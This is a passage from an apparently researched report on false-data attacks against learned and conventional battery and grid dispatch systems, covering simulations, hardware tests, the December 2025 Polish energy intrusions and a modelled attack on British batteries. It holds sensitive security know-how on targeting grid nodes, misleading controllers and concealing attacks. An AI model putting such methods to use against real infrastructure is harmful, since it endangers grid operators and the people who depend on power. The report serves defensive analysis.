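Cramer ran the test for every day of 2019 with two neural network forecasters and a LASSO regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients. As the attacks grew, profits with either neural network fell quickly and turned into losses, while profits with the linear forecaster fell much more slowly. The study plots these results on a scale from −€40,000 to €30,000 but does not give exact amounts. For comparison, one fully reversed cycle a day at an assumed price difference of €20 per MWh would cost about €48 a day, or €17,500 a year.

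The optimiser was the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the forecaster. This is some of the clearest evidence that learning adds to the harm, but the linear forecaster was robust mainly because its predictions depended largely on a constant term and little on its inputs. Without an attack, it earned significantly less than the neural networks, so a company that chose it would accept lower everyday earnings in exchange for the protection.

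Cramer's *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management* compared a grid battery with a chlorine plant and found considerable financial losses, particularly for the battery. Their physical limits may explain the difference. The chlorine plant modelled in 2026 can exceed its normal power by only 13%, so it would need about 23 hours to fill a tank that holds three hours of production, whereas many batteries can fully charge or discharge in a few hours. The plant also has to buy most of its electricity whatever the forecast, while every trade a battery makes depends on prices.

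### Shortfalls without any attack

A learned trader can earn far less than an optimiser even with correct data. *Optimization of Battery Energy Storage System in the Estonian Energy Markets* (Mykhailenko, 2025) compared learned agents with the type of linear optimiser that the energy company Eesti Energia uses. Both received true prices. In a simplified task with six trading hours a day, the best agent earned an average of €33,634 over 15 days, or 85.5% of the optimiser's €39,359. With all 24 hours, the best agent earned €73,102 against €112,709, or 65%.

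The agent generally charged when prices were low and discharged when they were high, but it spread its trades over too many hours. It also made small discharges at moderate prices when it should have waited. In an earlier six-hour test, adding the next day's prices raised the optimiser's profit by 13% but didn't help the agent.

These shortfalls can make adversarial regret a misleading measure for choosing between schedulers. Suppose an optimiser earns €100 on true data and loses 20% of that to an attack, while an agent earns €65 and loses 10%. The agent has the smaller regret but earns only €58.50 under attack, compared with the optimiser's €80.

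Mykhailenko argues that learned agents may do better than optimisers when forecasts are poor, because an optimiser treats its forecast as correct. Giannuzzo, Minuto and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Investigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Advantages and Response to Different Forecast Error Distribution*, using a 4 MWh battery and Italian prices from 2024. They added errors of up to 15% to the forecasts and compared a PPO agent with particle swarm optimisation, the search method Wan and colleagues used to compute attacks on demand response.

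| Forecast errors | Agent's annual profit | Swarm method's annual profit | Agent's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent each hour, spread evenly up to ±15% | €73,000 | €47,000 | 55.4% |
| Independent each hour, mostly small | €70,000 | €64,500 | 8.7% |
| Persistent from hour to hour, mostly near the limits | €62,000 | €58,000 | 7.2% |

The agent beat particle swarm optimisation every time, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. Particle swarm optimisation doesn't guarantee the best schedule for the prices it receives, whereas a linear optimiser does. The agent also received the true price for the current hour along with the forecast. Giannuzzo and colleagues report no results with error-free forecasts, so the agent might have had part of its advantage even without errors.

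The swarm method's results fit the explanation from the factory study. The method earned €11,000 more with the persistent errors than with the evenly spread independent ones, although the persistent errors were usually larger. Errors that change every hour can put the prices of neighbouring hours in the wrong order, while persistent errors tend to move those prices together. The agent, however, earned less with the persistent errors than with the evenly spread ones. It also earned more with the evenly spread errors than with the mostly small ones, so the size of the errors can't explain its results.

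All of these errors were random. An agent that handles random errors well may still be vulnerable to an attacker. In CityLearn, random noise had little effect, but much smaller errors chosen by an attacker did real damage.

### When many customers react to false prices

A price error can move a lot of power even when it costs the optimiser's owner almost nothing. If electricity costs €50.00 per MWh in one hour and €50.10 in another, falsely lowering the second price by 20 cents can shift 10 MWh of charging into that hour. The owner pays only €1 more, but the local line must carry an extra 10 MW when it might already be heavily loaded. Many small batteries or flexible appliances cause the same problem if they all react to the same false price.

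Tang, Guerrero and Zio (2024), in *Securing demand–response in smart grids against false pricing attacks*, simulated this on a 34-node test network. Their customers have no neural networks. When a customer responds to the current price, software in the smart meter chooses the demand d that maximises the benefit of using electricity minus its cost:

ωd − βd²/2 − price × d

The parameter ω differs between customers, and β sets how quickly extra electricity becomes less useful. The best demand is (ω − price)/β, as long as it is within the customer's limits. In an invented example with ω = 6, β = 1 and a true price of 2, the customer uses 4 units. A false price of 1 raises this by 25%, to 5 units. If the bill uses the true price, the extra unit costs 2 and brings a benefit of 1.5, so the customer loses only 0.5.

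The attacker in the simulation halves the price shown to selected customers at 5 p.m., when the real-time price is already well below the one announced the day before. The larger the gap between the two prices, the more likely customers are to respond. If the extra demand would overload a line, the operator disconnects some load.

Falsifying the price at two nodes left 0.31% of demand unserved. The share rose to 0.90% with eight nodes and 1.96% with 16. The best targets were mostly in the middle and far parts of the network, and nearly all the attacks included one of the largest consumers. In a network with 2 MW of demand, 1.96% would be about 39 kW. The outage is small, but it is a physical violation, and the software caused it by optimising correctly for a false price.

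The market offers some protection because the operator raises the next hour's price when demand exceeds the schedule. This discourages further consumption unless the attacker keeps falsifying the price. Protecting a single node also helped, cutting the unserved share from 0.38% to about 0.17% when the attacker could reach four nodes. With 16 nodes under attack, the share fell from 1.96% to 1.2%, a 39% reduction, which is less than the 50% to 70% that Tang and colleagues report overall.

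The study's simplified power-flow model checks line capacity but not voltage, so it may miss some physical effects. The study does show that customers can cause a load problem without learned agents. Learned agents trained the same way could add to the risk by making the same mistakes at the same time, but identical optimisers have that weakness too.

### Learned controllers that resisted better

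In one direct comparison, learned controllers were less vulnerable than conventional ones. Shereen and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology simulated an islanded microgrid with four generators. They gave false voltage and frequency measurements to two conventional voltage controllers and two learned ones. The attacker was also a learning agent and could change each voltage reading by up to 0.1 per unit.

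| Voltage controller | Largest deviation, attack trained on that controller | Largest deviation, any of the four trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.166 | 0.169 |
| Conventional, ignores extreme readings from neighbours | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Learned with PPO | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| Learned with advantage actor-critic | 0.068 | 0.089 |

Even random false readings disturbed the standard conventional controller more than trained attacks disturbed the learned ones.

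The researchers attribute this resistance partly to the randomness of the learned controllers' actions, which made it harder to train an attack against them. But a controller can still be vulnerable even if it is hard to train an attack against it. An attack trained on a conventional controller moved the PPO controller's voltage by 0.066, while the attack trained on the PPO controller itself moved it by only 0.048. Someone who tested only the second attack would have concluded that the voltage stayed within the usual 5% limit.

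The design of the conventional controllers may explain much of the remaining gap. They adjust a generator's voltage until its reading matches the target, so if all the readings are 0.1 too high, the true voltage ends up about 0.1 too low. The learned controllers don't have this rule and use only the current and previous measurements, so they may follow false readings less closely. They might also correct a genuine voltage error less completely, which would be a disadvantage in normal operation.

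These controllers act every 5 milliseconds and don't schedule batteries or buy electricity, so the result may not apply to dispatch. But it shows that replacing a model-based controller with a learned one doesn't always increase vulnerability.

### Which false data a physical model can absorb

A conventional scheduler contains an explicit model of its equipment, which largely shields it from small errors in prices. Kortmann and Cramer point out that false prices change the cost of each schedule but not which schedules the plant's limits permit. The optimiser therefore never schedules more power than the plant can take, however wrong the prices are, and a small price error can cause only a small loss.

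This protection covers errors in the prices that reach the optimiser. But a neural forecaster can turn a small change in a wind forecast into a much larger price error, which the optimiser then uses to set the schedule. Adding such a forecaster restores some of a learned agent's sensitivity, although the schedule still stays within the plant's limits.

False load or charge data are more dangerous because they change which schedules appear feasible. Suppose an operator can start up to three generators of 100 MW each, and tomorrow's demand will be 205 MW. An attacker who lowers the forecast by 5%, to about 195 MW, can make two generators appear sufficient. The grid is then 5 MW short unless the operator has reserves that can start quickly. If the true demand is 195 MW and the attacker raises the forecast to 205 MW, the operator pays to start an unnecessary third generator. Real operators keep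 a reserve margin that would absorb an error this small, but a larger error could use it up.

Attackers may be able to falsify such forecasts indirectly. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) describes attacks that alter the temperatures a load-forecasting model reads. An attacker who cannot inspect the model can estimate its gradients from a limited number of queries. The paper finds that the falsified forecasts can lead conventional software to start and run generators uneconomically or insecurely.

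Switching from an agent to an optimiser after an alarm, as in Zhang's system, should therefore help most when the false data are prices.

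## Evidence from hardware tests, deployed systems and real intrusions

All the attacks on schedulers described so far took place in simulation, even when the control centre ran on a separate computer, as in the work by Xiao and colleagues. Two searches of news reports found no confirmed attack on a learned dispatch agent in the field, and a search of preprints posted since June 2024 found no hardware test of such an attack. A web search found no commercial product whose maker documents a dispatch agent trained by reinforcement learning. Companies seldom publish how their trading software works, so these searches can't rule out that such agents are in use or have been attacked.

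Intruders have reached the kind of equipment that these agents would control. In December 2025, they disabled controllers at about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They had enough access to interrupt generation, but the official account describes wrecked devices and does not mention falsified readings.

### How close learned agents are to real batteries

Pérez, Lobos and Bonacic (2026), in *Integrated forecasting and deep reinforcement learning for price-based self-scheduling of PV-BESS*, evaluated a learned scheduler with operating data from three large solar and battery plants in Chile, because most earlier studies had relied on simulation. Operating data can show whether a schedule would have made money at a particular plant, but testing how the plant's protection would react to a bad command requires giving an agent control of a real battery.

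An energy management system tells a large battery when to charge and discharge, according to *Securing Battery Energy Storage Systems from Cyberthreats* (2025), a white paper by Fox-Penner, Tonkin and colleagues, funded by the battery supplier Fluence. The system follows instructions from the grid operator, the battery's operator or its own economic optimisation. A learned agent could take over that optimisation. Manufacturers are also adding AI to battery management systems, and this proprietary software is hard for outsiders to check. Learned software at that level would be much closer to the battery's safety functions than a dispatch agent is.

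EPRI mentions several commercial AI products for energy storage, but AI in this field is used for health monitoring and maintenance as well as dispatch. Several studies from Saman Zonouz's laboratory at Georgia Tech have shown that false data can trick AI systems. The university's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) still describes AI that modifies grid operations as a future possibility.

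### Hardware tests with learned defenders

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real control equipment exchanges signals with a simulator that calculates the grid's behaviour in real time. This exposes delays and computing limits that an ordinary simulation can miss. Several recent tests of this kind include a learned agent, but they use it to defend the grid.

The agent in *Smart Grid Security* (2024) activates protection schemes on simulated grids with 14, 37 and 39 nodes. The agent kept the frequency within safe limits in the worst case, in which an attacker used hijacked devices to manipulate 30% of the load.

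*Learning-Enabled Adaptive Voltage Protection Against Load Alteration Attacks On Smart Grids* (2024) comes closer to an attack on dispatch because the attacker falsifies readings, in this case the temperatures sent to internet-connected heating and cooling units at the grid's least stable node. The false temperatures change how much electricity the units use, and a learned agent responds by adjusting the thresholds at which voltage protection acts. This may help against the attack, but it also gives the agent influence over a safety setting. If an attacker could mislead the agent too, the voltage protection would no longer be fully independent.

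Testing a learned defender against a fixed list of attacks can make it look safer than it is. *ROAM* (2026) tested one against a second learning agent, which chose each false-data injection in response to the defender's latest action. The defender used a moving-target defence, which repeatedly rearranges part of a system so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. The adaptive attacks exposed weaknesses that fixed scenarios had missed and that depended on the grid's layout. The reported hardware results concern speed. On a 118-node grid, each rearrangement took less than 18 milliseconds on average and left the defence blind for 2.6% of its decision cycle.

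A fourth test used no false data. In *Admittance-Guided Inverter Dispatch Command Manipulation Attack* (2026), the researchers calculated which of a microgrid's inverters was most vulnerable and which power command would destabilise it. Two seconds into the test, they sent that command to the inverter, and the whole microgrid became unstable.

The harmful signal was a dispatch command, so a misled agent could in principle issue it too. An attacker would first need an electrical model of the microgrid to find a harmful value, and would then have to steer the agent to that value. In CityLearn, dictating an agent's exact action required conspicuous changes to its data. An attacker who could command the inverter directly would still need the model but would not have to manipulate the agent.

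### How seldom attack studies test realism

The shortage of realistic tests extends beyond energy. Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, reviewed 50 studies of machine learning in connected industrial equipment, 28 of which present attacks. Of those 28, 14 consider only white-box attackers, six only black-box and five only grey-box. The other three consider more than one kind, and only one compares white-box and black-box attacks on the same target.

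Few of the 50 studies tested their methods in a real industrial environment. One reports physical timing, for a motor that updated every 0.093 seconds. The attack could drive the motor at 100 to 280 revolutions per minute. None of the studies measures how close an attack came to the fail-safe threshold at which protective equipment activates. That margin largely determines whether false data can physically damage a battery or power line. Many of the studies concern software that detects network intrusions, so the percentages may differ for dispatch.

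One experiment in the review used a real industrial controller connected to simulated water tanks. The researchers disguised harmful traffic so that a neural network used for intrusion detection would let it through. The traffic then made water levels surge and shut the controller down.

Alsaidlani and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker on a learned controller needs only to interact with the system and observe its responses. Learning an attack this way still takes a lot of practice. One learned attack in the review needed about 600 training episodes, which would take 600 days on a battery if each episode lasted a day. Neal and colleagues trained an attacker against a microgrid controller on 1,000 repetitions of the same two days, equivalent to almost five and a half years of operation. A real attacker would have to practise on a simulator that closely matched the victim's site, and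 building one requires much of the inside knowledge that a black-box attack supposedly doesn't need.

### What the intruders did in Poland

The best-documented recent intrusions took place on 29 December 2025, during a period of snowstorms and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer security teams, covers intrusions at wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* adds a smaller plant.

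| Target | What the intruders did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Corrupted or erased the software of controllers and reset communication devices | Grid operators lost contact and remote control, but generation continued |
| Plant that heats nearly half a million customers | Tried to erase data on its computers | Security software blocked the attempt |
| Plant that heats about 50,000 residents | Stopped industrial controllers and locked them with a password | A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down briefly, but customers kept their heat and power |

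The intruders could also have disrupted generation at the farms. According to CERT Polska, even the loss of all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

At two sites, the intruders also disabled protection relays, the devices that detect electrical faults and isolate the affected equipment. They deleted essential files, which made the relays shut down and left them unable to restart. A relay that takes its own measurements may still be reachable over the same network as the site's other equipment. Independent protection therefore has to be secure against remote changes as well as false readings.

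The attack on the smaller heat and power plant was hard to recognise. The intruders had reached the plant through a wind farm and a grid operator's private mobile network, then explored its systems for about a week. The turbine stopped during maintenance work, so the company assumed a contractor had made a mistake and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the others that day. By then, staff had restored the controllers to their factory settings, which got the plant running sooner but erased the logs. The investigation took more than three months.

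### Other intrusions and exposed equipment

Attacks have also caused longer interruptions. *UK power facility disabled for days after suspected state-linked cyberattack* (Jones, 2026) reports one such interruption, amid a wave of attacks on vulnerable industrial devices in the water and energy sectors. The facility's loss of service shows physical disruption, but it doesn't show that the attackers used false data.

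Many solar plants can be reached from the internet. Casey (2026), in *Researchers find almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to internet cyberattacks*, describes a Dutch survey of commercial equipment. This exposure gives attackers more places to look for weak passwords and outdated software, which helped the intruders in Poland, according to an industry representative in Evertiq's *Solceller kan bli hackarnas väg in i elnätet* (2026). It doesn't mean that anyone has broken into a plant, or that an outsider could change its output.

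Small sites may also have fewer legal duties. Denmark's new security rules cover companies that handle more than 25 MW, which leaves out many smaller installations. The microgrid that Xiao and colleagues simulated would be well below that threshold. Brian Vad Mathiesen, an energy planning professor quoted by Evertiq, says one compromised solar plant poses little threat to the grid, but a coordinated attack on many could cause local power cuts. According to the same article, attacks on private solar systems are unlikely to cause a nationwide blackout.

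An attack that interrupts communication can also mislead an agent if the agent keeps using the last reading it received. *Cybersecurity Considerations for Battery Energy Storage Systems* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a 2019 incident in which attackers exploited a solar farm's firewall and made it restart repeatedly for 12 hours, interrupting communication. The 100 kWh battery in the earlier calculations loses about 56 kWh of stored energy when it discharges at 50 kW for an hour, so a charge reading frozen for that hour would end up about 56 percentage points too high. Software can prevent this by checking the age of each reading and switching to a safe schedule when the data are old.

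O'Brien, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, also describes a hypothetical attack in which false voltage readings lead to overcharging and fire. Investigators do not suspect foul play in the battery fires at Moss Landing, California, in 2022 and 2025.

### Why falsify data when commands would do

An intruder who can command a battery directly has little reason to manipulate the inputs of the software that normally controls it. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's distribution networks, intruders opened circuit breakers with legitimate remote commands, according to Fox-Penner and colleagues. In Poland, intruders stopped or wrecked controllers. Both methods are simpler than computing a perturbation and have more certain results. In CityLearn, by comparison, even untargeted attacks that used the agent's weights did only modest harm.

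False data could be a better way to stay hidden. The usual precedent is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility. O'Brien cites it as a case in which false readings made the centrifuges spin out of control. Fox-Penner and colleagues give an account closer to the known facts, in which the malware damaged the centrifuges with commands that drove them between operating extremes and used false readings to avoid detection.

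Misleading the agent would conceal an attack in a different way. The agent's order would come from the authorised software through the usual channel, so nothing in the command log would look unusual. Investigators would have to compare the agent's inputs with the true conditions, which is possible only if someone kept a separate record of both. Direct commands can also escape suspicion, as the supposed contractor's error in Poland shows. Concealment matters much more to an attacker who wants the harm to continue for months than to a saboteur who needs a few hours.

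The better argument for false data attacks is that some attackers can reach the data but not the controller. Fox-Penner and colleagues point out that energy market and billing systems directly affect operations but usually run on business networks, which are more exposed than the networks that control equipment. Someone who broke into a price service could not order a battery to discharge but could change its agent's expected earnings. Similarly, the cheating households in Elshazly and colleagues' simulation could alter their own meter readings but could not control the charging coordinator.

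An intruder in a price service probably can't access the agent's weights or its other inputs, which limits the attack. The strongest attacks in CityLearn used the weights and changed many inputs at once. The site's owner can also compare the price with a second source, such as the power exchange's website. Load and charge readings are harder to check this way, but an attacker usually has to get closer to the equipment to change them.

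Ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, is also a simpler option for an attacker who wants money. It accounted for most of the industrial incidents that the security firm Dragos responded to, according to Fox-Penner and colleagues. A quarter of the ransomware cases stopped operations completely. Misleading a dispatch agent would make more sense for someone who profits from the resulting trades, or for a competitor who wants to cause a lasting, unexplained loss.

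### A modelled attack on British batteries

In September 2026, the London security firm Centrii published a model of a coordinated attack on British grid batteries. Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* describes the scenario, in which an attacker takes command of 400 of Britain's roughly 1,400 battery units, causing a national blackout and £2 billion to £10 billion in damage. The attack uses unauthorised commands, not false observations.

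Centrii estimates a 92.1% chance that a major attack will hit at least a million people by 2031, or about 40% a year if the risk were constant over five years. According to New Energy World, moderate security measures would reduce the five-year figure to 78%, and mandatory certification with regular drills would reduce it to 61%. The estimates come from 10,000 simulation runs based on assumptions about how often attackers succeed, how fast their skills improve and how quickly the battery fleet grows. No such attack has ever happened, so the results depend on those assumptions. Centrii sells security to energy companies and therefore has a commercial interest in the result.

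The same research suggests that only 11 to 21 units of 2 MW could destabilise a regional grid. Centrii extrapolated this figure from a study of a much smaller system and doesn't reconcile it with the 400 units for all of Britain.

The model is more useful for showing what an attack would look like. Batteries that stabilise grid frequency are supposed to switch between charging and discharging in less than a second, so a harmful switch can resemble a normal one. Rafael Narezzi, Centrii's chief executive, suggests looking for batteries that amplify a disturbance when they should dampen it, at several sites that share only a control platform. A badly tuned controller could do the same by accident. After Spain's blackout in April 2025, a panel of 49 experts took 11 months to conclude that there had been no cyberattack, partly because the plants that disconnected first had kept no recordings.

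A dispatch agent acts too slowly to cause rapid oscillations, but a shared platform could still spread its mistakes across many batteries. A few cloud-based trading platforms control hundreds of megawatts each. If they all received the same false price, their batteries might switch direction at the start of the same interval. Switching from full discharge to full charge changes the balance of supply and demand by twice the batteries' power. Britain's grid can lose 1,320 MW suddenly and stay within its legal frequency limits, so 660 MW of batteries, about a tenth of the fleet, could use up that margin by switching at once. A gradual or scheduled change would give the grid operator time to respond.

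### What independent protection can stop

Real installations have several safeguards that can stop a bad command from causing physical damage. Each protects against certain harms, provided its own measurements are correct and nobody has changed its settings.

| Protection | What it monitors | Harm it can stop | Harm that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery management cut-off | Cell voltage, current and temperature | Overcharge, deep discharge and overheating | A battery that is empty when the site needs it |
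| Inverter trip | Voltage and frequency at the inverter | Long periods of abnormal voltage or frequency | Overloaded lines, and the loss of supply that follows a trip |
| Limit at the grid connection | Power or current between the site and the grid | Overload of the site's own connection | Overloads elsewhere in the network |
| Operator review | Alarms, readings and schedules | Faults that last long enough for someone to act | Short events, and anything that false readings hide from the operator |

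The design of a connection limit affects whether the site's customers lose power. In the earlier example of a false load forecast, a site with a 120 kW connection used 100 kW and charged its battery at 50 kW, exceeding the limit by 30 kW. A controller that reduced the charging to 20 kW would remove the excess without affecting customers. A simple relay would disconnect the whole site, protecting the cable but leaving 100 kW of load without power unless the battery could supply it.

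A dispatch agent normally works above the electronics that keep a battery safe. O'Brien presents an industry classification that puts the lower levels of battery management and the fire protection system in a safety category, because their failure could injure people or damage equipment. The controllers that coordinate groups of batteries or a whole site are in an operational category. According to the classification, compromising them could take the battery offline but would not create a safety risk. This supports the view that a misled scheduler alone is unlikely to start a fire if the lower levels still work.

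The separation is not always complete. Fox-Penner and colleagues describe the battery management system as the deepest point that remote users can reach, and cell manufacturers often send it software updates. In one of O'Brien's hypothetical attacks, a tampered update removes an energy management system's safety limits. An attacker who could do this could cause damage without misleading a dispatch agent.

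Operator review may also offer less protection than expected. Many large batteries have no staff on site, and their remote supervisors depend on the kind of communication links that failed at the Polish farms.

None of these protections is designed to detect an unprofitable schedule. If false prices lead an agent to charge in expensive hours and discharge in cheap ones, the battery can still stay within its voltage, current and temperature limits. Fox-Penner and colleagues estimate that an outage caused by a cyberattack could cost the owner of a 100 MW, 400 MWh battery in the US up to $1.2 million. If prices differ by $50 per MWh, one fully reversed cycle costs about $40,000, so at one cycle a day false data would take 30 days to cause the same loss. An attack that caused a tenth of that daily loss would take 300 days.

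The owner could detect such a loss by comparing the battery's earnings with what a simple schedule would have earned at the true prices. Those prices must come from a source separate from the agent's feed, and a poor result would not prove an attack. The best agent in Mykhailenko's full-day test earned only 65% of the optimiser's profit with correct data, so the owner could easily mistake a further loss of a few per cent from an attack for the agent's usual poor performance.
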